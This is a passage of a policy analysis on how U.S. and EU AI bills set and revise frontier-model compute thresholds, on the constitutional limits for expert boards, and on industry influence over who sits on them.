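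The one-way rule has a reasonable justification. Lowering a threshold puts duties on companies that Congress chose to leave alone, so an agency that can do this can expand its own authority. Start-ups can also plan around a figure that only Congress can lower. But the rule protects all start-ups below the threshold, including dangerous ones. Congress could set a narrower limit on the agency by letting it lower the threshold to a stated minimum, or by letting it designate individual models based on published evidence.

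The clause's cross-references also need correcting. They cite definitions (l), (o) and (v), but the bill uses numbers for its definitions, not letters. The letters correspond to 12, 15 and 22, which are the right definitions, so a court would probably work out what Congress meant. A company facing a penalty of up to $1 million a day might still dispute the references.

Officials could change other parts of the test much more freely. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. The commerce secretary could publish methods for judging whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to apply them before making a final finding. The IVOs, the licensed private assessors, would propose their own benchmarks and keep them current, since the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes an IVO's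 methods obsolete. The working definition of danger could therefore become stricter several times between threshold reviews for developers above 10^26, without affecting those below it.

Outside experts have a small role under the bill. It provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, but only to advise on granting and revoking IVO licences. An outside scientist could comment on a proposed threshold increase, as anyone could, but would have no proposal to comment on if the Under Secretary decided against an increase. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so its sponsors may well bring this clause back in 2027.

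### Approval by Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep the decision in Congress. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, and would bar them from deploying a model unless they complied. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

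A joint resolution of this kind needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, like a bill, so the energy secretary would gain little more than the right to suggest a change. But the arrangement is constitutionally very safe. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, because a change in people's legal rights has to go through both chambers and the president, as a joint resolution does.

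There is also a good democratic argument for putting changes to a vote in Congress. The definition determines who faces fines of at least $1 million a day, and voters can hold a senator responsible for that. But requiring a vote can cause delay. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 senators can block a final vote, so a company that likes the old definition needs only to keep 41 of them from supporting a change. The bill's own progress is not encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Legisletter, 2025) lists its latest action as the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

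The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force lawmakers to look at the definition again. Seven years is a long time to wait, because if the compute needed for a given skill halved every eight months, it would fall more than a thousandfold over that period.

Congress has dealt with this kind of deadlock before. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission drew up a list, the president accepted or rejected the whole list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution against them. Members who didn't want to vote for a closure could do nothing and let it happen. A similar rule for AI would let an expert proposal take effect after, say, 60 days unless Congress blocked it, so delay would help whoever wanted the change.

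### California's board and its successor

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed most of the members, and legislative leaders would have appointed the rest. The board would have included seats for the AI industry and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations to update the computing thresholds. Those regulations would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

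The agency therefore wrote the updates, and the board could veto them. This gave the board more power than an adviser has, but a veto is most useful to people who want to keep the current rule. If the board refused to approve the first update, or the agency never finished it, the original threshold of 10^26 stayed in force. A board majority that thought the threshold was too high couldn't lower it without the agency.

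The board and agency could not have extended SB 1047 to Birch, even working together. The bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, and the agency could adjust that figure only for inflation. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold by a factor of a hundred, cheaper models would have remained exempt. A drafter who wants a revisable test has to check that its fixed parts don't cancel the effect of changes to the rest.

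SB 53, the law California did adopt, has no such board. It requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. As under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the definitions change only if legislators vote to change them. California's legislature passes AI bills far more often than Congress does, so this requirement is less of an obstacle there than in Washington.

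The two bills also gave the reviser different instructions. SB 1047 told the agency to keep the threshold on models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 tells the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" of AI development. As training runs grow and methods improve, SB 1047's instruction tends to push the threshold down, while SB 53's tends to push it up. Two honest officials with the same evidence could therefore recommend opposite changes if they followed different bills.

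### The European scientific panel

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold, and sets up a panel of independent scientists to warn the Commission about models the threshold misses. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

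A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. A low threshold therefore does less harm, because a company with a harmless model can overturn the presumption, although it has to persuade the Commission.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can raise or lower the figure, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. It does so through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

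The threshold of 10^25 operations may need to change soon. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Until the Commission acts, the developers of those models bear the burden of the delay.

To designate a single model below 10^25, the Commission considers listed criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

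The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model, and eventually require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The panel also advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and helps develop ways of testing them.

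The Commission selects the panel's members for their current scientific or technical expertise and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, a strict condition in a field where so many specialists work for providers. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications for 60 places that June, so the panel has had little time to build a record.

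On paper, this is the best of the arrangements for dealing with small, dangerous models. Its weakness is the Commission's discretion. The Commission picks the panel's scientists and decides whether to act on their alerts, and the panel has to ask it to request documents from developers. The Act itself sets no deadline for answering an alert, and a developer below the threshold benefits from any delay.

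### Courts

A court can also end up deciding what counts as dangerous. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of certain models it deemed unsafe and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies could sue after the government acted, but Reuters did not report a requirement for a judge to approve the block first. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

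Their proposal also included a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A duty like this has no number to revise, and its meaning develops with each decision by the secretary or a judge. It can therefore keep up with the technology, but companies have to learn the standard from one another's disputes.

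Who gains from delay depends on when a court gets involved. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department has to ask a judge to halt a model, so the model keeps running during the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can suspend the model before going to court. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and apart from constitutional claims, no court may review it until the secretary issues a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding. A judge can set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of business to a mistaken order before a judge looked at the evidence, though those weeks may also be when a correct order matters most.

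The Senate talks had reached a standstill by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Trump had suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

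The main arrangements for changing a threshold compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Whom delay helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | People who want ordinary large models to stay covered |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress and the president, on the energy secretary's proposal | Either | Developers of capable models below 10^26 |
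| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with the board's approval | Either, but the cost test stays | Developers of capable models below 10^26 |
| SB 53 | State legislature, on yearly advice | Either | Developers of capable models below 10^26 |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | Developers below 10^25, until the Commission designates their models |

### What the Constitution lets a board decide

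An American board that only gives advice raises few constitutional problems, but they begin when its criteria decide who has to pay a fine. Senator Warner's bill stops just short of this with its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would be based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Suppose Congress made the Board's findings binding, and the Board then classed any model that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises as a frontier model. A company whose model scored 62% would face the bill's daily fine if it stayed unregistered, while a company whose model scored 58% would not.

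The 62% company could argue that Congress had given away its power to make law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let others fill in the details of a statute only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has applied this requirement leniently, and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for failing to meet it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. The law sets no maximum, but the majority found that its provisions on the fund's purpose and beneficiaries gave the Commission enough guidance.

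By that standard, Warner's reference to tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health would probably survive. But the three dissenters wanted a stricter rule, and a careful drafter would not rely on the present majority lasting for decades. Listing the dangers the Board may consider, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks, would make the law easier to defend in court and easier to follow.

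Giving the decision to a private body is riskier. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It objected to private parties governing others whose interests might conflict with their own. The same objection applies to an AI standards group that OpenAI or Google dominates. A private body can still do much of the work if the government keeps final authority. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to project the telephone fund's costs because the company was subordinate to the Commission, which made the final decision.

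The FRONTIER Act's IVOs look fairly safe under these cases because the Under Secretary approves their methods when granting a licence, and their findings don't lead directly to a fine. The lack of a direct fine also makes them easier to ignore. As written, the bill requires a very large developer to hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its recommendations, but sets no penalty for declining to carry them out. If the IVO sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who decides.

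A government board has to satisfy the Appointments Clause, which controls who may choose federal officers. Anyone who holds a continuing federal position and exercises significant authority is an officer. The president must appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under someone else's direction. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that members chosen by congressional leaders could not exercise the Federal Election Commission's enforcement powers. If Congress copied SB 1047's board and appointed some of its members, the board could therefore advise on regulations but not veto them.

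*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) is the closest precedent for an expert board with real power. It concerned the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteer medical experts. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private insurers must cover the services that the Task Force rates highly, at no charge to the patient. Employers who objected to this requirement argued that the Task Force's members were principal officers whom the Senate should have confirmed. The Court held, again by six to three, that they were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect.

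An AI board's criteria could be binding on the same terms, with the commerce secretary in the health secretary's place, but Congress would have to write the appointment rule carefully. In *Braidwood*, the Court had to rely on older statutes to find that the health secretary could appoint the members, because the law at issue let only the director of an agency inside the department "convene" them. NIST's director isn't the head of a department either, so a law that let the director appoint a binding AI board would be open to the same challenge. The law governing the Task Force also says that its members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The Court read this as compatible with the secretary's power to dismiss them.

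Even if the Board gets through all this, a judge may still have to decide whether the 62% model "poses a serious risk". Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view can persuade them, particularly on a technical subject, but they needn't accept it.

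Judges still have to respect a choice that Congress has clearly given to someone else. If a statute defines a frontier model as one that meets criteria the commerce secretary adopts by regulation, on the Board's recommendation, a court checks whether the criteria stay within the limits Congress set and whether the secretary explained them properly, but it doesn't set its own criteria. If the statute defines a frontier model only by "high levels of performance" and has a board publish its views, a judge could reasonably interpret the phrase independently, starting with its dictionary meaning. A few words in the definition can therefore affect the experts' influence more than anything in the rest of the bill.

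The legally safest version has the Board draft the criteria and the commerce secretary adopt them, but it also lets the secretary take no action on a finished draft. The company whose model scores 62% would then not need to convince the experts about hacking if it could persuade the secretary to wait.

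## Filling the seats on an AI advisory board

If officials adopt the criteria an expert board drafts, the board's members strongly influence which companies the law covers. The U.S. Senate text of Senator Warner's bill has detailed rules for choosing the members of an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would develop the process for determining which AI capabilities pose a serious risk. The rules cover terms, replacements and security clearances, but they don't set the number of members or limit how many may work for AI companies.

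### Size and categories of seat

Warner's bill has five officials select one or more members each. The commerce secretary then appoints members from outside the federal government. The board could have as few as about seven people, and the bill sets no upper limit. By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312), which lapsed with the previous Congress, would have capped its advisory committee on certifying AI systems at 15 members.

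Without a limit on the Board's size, the secretary can change its majority by adding members. If a board of 13 is split seven to six against a strict test for hacking ability, adding two members who favor the test would reverse the result. The bill doesn't clearly confine these appointments to the Board's first months. One added sentence setting a maximum size would prevent this problem.

The secretary chooses the outside members from four groups:

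- Leading technical experts who are not affiliated with an AI developer or provider
- Leading technical experts who are affiliated with one
- People with expertise in developing evaluations of AI models
- People with other knowledge that the secretary thinks would help the Board

The bill joins these groups with "and", so on a literal reading each member would have to be both affiliated and unaffiliated. The drafters presumably meant "or". A bigger problem is that the bill sets no minimum or maximum number of seats for any group. The secretary could appoint one independent expert and eight company employees, and the main legal obstacle would be the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which loosely requires "fair balance".

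A cap on the second group alone wouldn't solve this. An evaluator who works for OpenAI could take a seat in the third group, which has no restrictions on affiliation. The five officials could also choose company employees, because the bill doesn't require their picks to work for the government. A useful cap would therefore cover the whole Board and define "affiliated", since the bill doesn't specify whether the word includes a consultant or a former employee who still owns shares.

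Warner's definition of a frontier model covers risks to public health, but none of the four groups is specifically for biologists. The Sanders-Casar bill may have a similar gap. It would ban systems that help design biological and chemical weapons, but Sanders and Casar describe its Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board as made up of "experts on artificial intelligence". A computer scientist can measure how often a model answers questions about growing a virus, but it takes a virologist to judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

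S. 3312 would instead have required its committee to include representatives of universities, companies that develop or operate AI, consumers, "enabling technology companies", and unions in the technology sector. The secretary could have added anyone else who seemed appropriate. This list guaranteed representation for consumers and workers, which Warner's bill doesn't. But two of the five named interests were corporate, and "balanced composition" was the only limit on their share of the seats.

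### Who selects the members

The five officials who make the selections are the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary, and the directors of NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. All five work for the president. The health secretary and the energy secretary, whose department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, don't select anyone.

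The Commerce Department has most of the power over appointments, although the arrangement appears to divide it among agencies. If the Board had 13 members, one chosen by each of the five officials and eight from outside government, the commerce secretary would choose nine of them. The NIST director, who works in the same department, would choose a tenth.

The officials who choose the Board's members may have industry ties of their own. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, Trump's nominee to run CISA in November 2026 was Michael LoSapio, a cybersecurity officer at Palantir, which sells AI software to the government. This doesn't show that he would favor AI companies, and a CISA director who had never worked in the industry might be worse at the job. But a rule that counts only company employees on the Board won't cover this kind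 of connection.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a five-member board to investigate cyberattacks by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Confirmation lets senators question candidates in public about their ties to companies, but it can leave seats empty for a long time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and fills its five seats the same way, had only one member for about a year and a half from May 2020.

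Pesticide law offers another option. The administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency has to choose the seven members of the agency's scientific panel from 12 people nominated by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Congress could have the same two bodies nominate candidates for an AI board, which would also help get biologists onto it. The commerce secretary would still choose the members, but from a list that neither the secretary nor the companies had written.

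### Terms, the chair and replacements

Each member of Warner's Board would serve a term of "not longer than" three years and could serve a second. The bill doesn't set a minimum, so an official could appoint somebody for a year and see how they vote. It doesn't stagger the terms either. If all the first members got three years, their terms would end together, and the Board could lose most of its experience at once.

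Members elect the chair, who serves for at most two years. The chair approves subgroups and nominates replacements for members who leave before their terms end. The chair also approves meeting agendas after consulting the federal officer assigned to the Board, a task FACA normally leaves to that officer. The bill does not prevent an employee of an AI developer or the member picked by the NSA from being chair.

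The officials who select the first members have much less control over later members. The Board writes its own procedure for filling vacancies. It must vote on a seat at least 90 days before the term ends, although the bill doesn't say who proposes the candidates or whether the departing member can vote. When someone leaves early, the chair nominates a person from the same category "to the extent practicable", and a majority of the members must approve.

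This procedure gives the Board some independence, since a new president's officials can't refill seats as they fall empty, though they could still add seats. But it also lets the first majority keep choosing people who agree with it. If the NSA's pick resigned, the chair and the Board would choose the successor, with no formal role for the NSA director. The procedure would also create a constitutional problem if Congress made the Board's criteria binding, because the Appointments Clause doesn't let a board inside NIST appoint federal officers.

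### Security clearances

Warner's bill requires every member to obtain a security clearance. The commerce secretary sponsors each of them at the Top Secret level, with access to compartmented intelligence "as appropriate". Members need clearances because the Board would discuss newly found software flaws and intelligence about hackers, and its advice on cyber capabilities would be poor without that information.

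However, a clearance normally requires U.S. citizenship, and many leading AI researchers are not citizens. The rule would probably exclude Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, who are Canadian. Checks at this level also tend to take months, while the Board must meet and adopt its bylaws within 120 days of enactment. The first members able to attend classified sessions would be those who already have clearances, mostly officials, defense contractors or employees of companies with government contracts.

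A member loses their seat if they are denied a clearance or if the secretary "determines" that they should not see classified information. The bill lists no grounds for that second decision, so the secretary could use it to remove an awkward expert who had passed every check. It would be safer to let members without clearances keep their seats and leave the classified work to a cleared subgroup, since much of the work on evaluating models is public.

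### How four votes can carry a decision

The bill requires the Board to decide by a majority of those "present and voting". It leaves the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, to the bylaws that members adopt when they first meet.

Suppose the 13-member Board has five members picked by the officials, four outside experts who work for AI developers, and four other outside experts. The bylaws set the quorum at seven, so if only seven members attend and all of them vote, four votes carry a decision. The four company employees hold less than a third of the seats, but they could decide the matter alone if only three other members came. If all 13 members attended and voted, they would need three allies.

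How often this could happen depends on attendance. If the four employees attended every meeting and each of the other nine members attended half of them at random, exactly three of the nine would be present at about one meeting in six. If the nine attended 70% of meetings, that would fall to about one in fifty. It would be rare on a board with good attendance, but the Board only has to adopt an evaluation process once. Abstentions make it easier, because three votes are enough when two of the seven members present don't vote.

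Congress could prevent this by capping the number of affiliated members or raising the quorum. The table assumes that affiliated members vote together and that only a quorum attends.

| Rule | Votes needed | Can affiliated members carry a decision alone? | Can they block one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 affiliated, quorum of 7 | 4 of 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 affiliated, quorum of 8 | 5 of 8 | No | Yes |
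| 4 affiliated, quorum of 9 | 5 of 9 | No | No |
| 3 affiliated, quorum of 7 | 4 of 7 | No | No |

A higher quorum has a cost, because members can prevent a meeting by staying away. With a quorum of ten, the four employees could do this whenever they expected to lose, since only nine people would be left. For a board of *N* members that includes a bloc of *a*, the quorum has to satisfy:

2*a* + 1 ≤ quorum ≤ *N* − *a*

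The lower limit ensures that the bloc is always outnumbered, and the upper limit ensures that everyone else can meet without it. With 13 members and a bloc of four, nine is the only quorum that works. With a bloc of five, the quorum would have to be at least 11 and at most eight, which is impossible. In general, a suitable quorum exists only if the bloc has less than a third of the seats, so that is a sensible cap on affiliated members.

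The officials' picks could also form a bloc, the largest on this board. If the White House told all five how to vote, they could decide any vote at a meeting attended by nine or fewer members. A board with five such members would need at least 16 seats and a quorum of 11 to be safe from them.

These examples assume that the company employees vote together, but they may not. Developers that publish their models want different rules from those that keep them private, and a large company may be happy with a test that would ruin a small one. The employees are more likely to agree on questions such as whether companies may run the evaluations themselves.

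Conflict-of-interest rules would also affect the vote count. Warner's Board would write its own policy, which must require members to disclose financial and employment ties publicly and bar them from votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". A process for evaluating every frontier model arguably benefits no company directly, in which case all four employees could vote. If it were instead judged to benefit all their employers, all four would have to step aside. If they still counted towards the quorum of seven, two of the remaining three members could set the national definition of dangerous AI.

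### Advisory and investigative boards in other bills

Roll Call reported that the Sanders-Casar board would advise a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would write the rules, and advanced systems would need its approval before public deployment. In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would develop the safety rules. But as the sponsors describe the bill, the scientists would only advise the department, which would make the decisions.

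The sponsors promise "independent scientific and technical advice" in their summary but don't say who would choose the experts or what they should be independent of. Those details matter more here than in Warner's bill, because this department could keep a company's product off the market and some violations could lead to prison.

The committee in S. 3312 would have advised the commerce secretary on standards for testing and certifying what the bill called "critical-impact" AI systems. It would have had to give "consensus recommendations" on whether to issue, change or revoke a standard. If consensus means unanimity, no bloc of four could secure a recommendation on its own, but any single member could block one, which would favor anyone who prefers the existing standard or no standard at all.

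The investigative boards would not help write the test, but their findings could show where it was wrong. On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. The bill would include rules on membership and conflicts of interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board could not regulate anyone, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability.

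According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the ROOT CAUSE board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents. A bloc large enough to block a vote would be as harmful as one large enough to win it, because members from AI companies wouldn't need to change a report if they could stop the investigation. Published criteria would help a little, because outsiders could ask why the board ignored an incident that met them.

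Markey's board could subpoena information and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The subpoena power weakens one common argument for industry seats, because a board that can force a company to hand over its records has less need for a member who works there. It still needs people who can understand the records.

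### Who has sat on AI advisory bodies

Business has supplied about half of the members of several AI advisory bodies, or more.

| Body | Members counted | From business | From elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 | About 13 | About 14 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, first appointments of 2026 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
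| European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018 | 52 | Nearly half | More than half |

The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Ten of the 22 members ran technology companies or major divisions of them. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Three more ran an airline, an oil company and a defense contractor. The rest were three public officials and six people from universities, research institutes and civil-society groups.

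The board had many industry members but none from Meta, the main American publisher of open models at the time. It helped the department produce a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. On the day Trump took office two months later, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees, including this one. He wrote in a memo quoted by ExecutiveGov that future committees would focus "solely on advancing our critical mission to protect the homeland".

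Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law passed at the start of 2021, and the commerce secretary named its first 27 members in 2022. About a dozen worked for companies that make or sell AI, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic, and one headed a software trade association. Seven were professors, and most of the rest came from nonprofits. The law called for members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories, which probably helps explain the even split. Like Warner's bill, though, it set no quotas, so another secretary could have chosen very differently.

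The membership of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology can change sharply between presidents, because each one creates the council by executive order and can fill it with almost anyone. President Biden named 30 members in 2021, of whom 20 belonged to the National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific societies. Trump's first 13 appointments, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Only the physicist John Martinis was known mainly as a scientist, and he had co-founded a quantum-computing company. Trump has asked this council for a report on AI risks, so several of the members writing it may have most of their wealth in companies that the report could affect.

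The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI started work in 2018. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was asked to help draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry members insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members.

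This account comes from a member who lost the argument. A company representative might say that the group's job was to write guidelines and that prohibitions were for legislators. Legislators did later take up part of the list when the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some kinds of social scoring. But Metzinger's account suggests that a minority can get its way when every member has to sign the same document.

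### The argument over industry seats

The best reason to have company employees on a board is that they know things outsiders don't. A professor can read a model's published evaluation, but an engineer at the frontier laboratory that built it has seen how it behaved before safety training and knows which tests it could pass after another week's work. Warner's Board would also recommend ways to secure models against theft and to assess risks from a developer's own staff. Few people outside the companies have done either at a large scale.

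Industry members can also tell a board early that a proposed test won't work. And companies will try to influence the definition whether or not they have seats. It is better for them to do so at a committee meeting, where opponents can answer them and there is usually a public record, than in a private call to the commerce secretary.

People who work for an AI company may still be critical of it. The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for his employer, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. A board with these two in its affiliated seats might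 write a stricter test than a board of professors.

But the commerce secretary would be free to choose more agreeable employees, and an engineer who votes for a test that delays their company's next model can lose their job. The company can also keep paying its staff full salaries while they serve on the Board, whereas someone from a small nonprofit may struggle to find the time. Warner's bill doesn't say whether members are paid. If the Commerce Department paid outside experts, independent ones would find it easier to attend and vote, which would matter when votes are close.

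Industry members may also learn their competitors' secrets, because the Board can hold closed sessions on threat intelligence and "proprietary business information". An employee of one developer might hear about a rival's unreleased model. The bill's conflict policy must cover votes and deliberations, but not clearly what members read. A smaller company such as Birch, the invented developer with the efficient hacking model, is unlikely to have anyone on the Board and would have good reason to worry about competitors studying its product.

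The Cyber Safety Review Board is the best evidence that industry seats needn't make a board timid. It was a Homeland Security panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cyberattacks, and Huffman's memo ended it too. In 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American officials' email, the board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Its deputy chair was an executive at Google, a main competitor of Microsoft, and another member took her place for that review. The board could be blunt partly because neither Microsoft's staff nor its rivals were deciding what to say. A board that defines dangerous AI can't exclude interested companies as easily, because its decisions affect every developer.

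One compromise is to give company employees seats without votes, as the Food and Drug Administration does with the industry representatives on its drug committees. The board would still hear from the engineers, and the problem of four votes out of seven would disappear. But members usually vote only after spending months choosing which dangers to test for, and a well-prepared engineer without a vote may influence that choice more than a busy professor who has one.

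## How AI companies and funders influence the definition

Before an expert board first meets, lawmakers and lobbyists have already drafted its instructions. Developers hold the models it wants to examine, and most of its vocabulary comes from earlier laws. Companies and funders can influence all of this without having a seat on the board.

### Wording, tests and staff

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk comes largely from SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to a legislative committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act adopted most of the state definitions,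 as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A federal board would therefore inherit terms these groups had already fought over in California.

SB 53 also wrote existing company practices into law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, such as publishing safety frameworks. The public benefits if the law stops companies from dropping a good practice. But companies can also influence a future law by choosing what to do voluntarily now, and a danger that no company tests for is less likely to be included in the definition.

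Companies and advocates also work directly on the text of bills. In 2024, Anthropic helped bring about amendments to SB 1047, the earlier California bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (THE Journal, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The same year, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model bill with its own definition of a "frontier AI system". The blogger thezvi reviewed the bill in *RTFB*.

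AI companies can also influence the definition less visibly, by controlling test data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI built, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI said it hadn't trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't check this. They would have the same difficulty with a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

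A board depends on developers for evidence. Suppose a developer has run ten tests of whether its model helps novices grow a virus, and the board asks for the results. If the developer sends only the three most reassuring, the board may set its threshold too high even if no member has a conflict of interest. An industry member could warn the others about the missing seven, but only if the member's employer allowed it.

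People move between companies and government too. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, the federal testing center), joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano had moved from OpenAI to a research nonprofit and then to the institute. Anthropic has also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will become its chief global affairs officer. He was one of three leaders of the California working group whose 2025 report on thresholds informed SB 53. This doesn't show that he wrote the report with a job in mind, but members of a future board will know that such jobs exist.

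### Anthropic's draft bill

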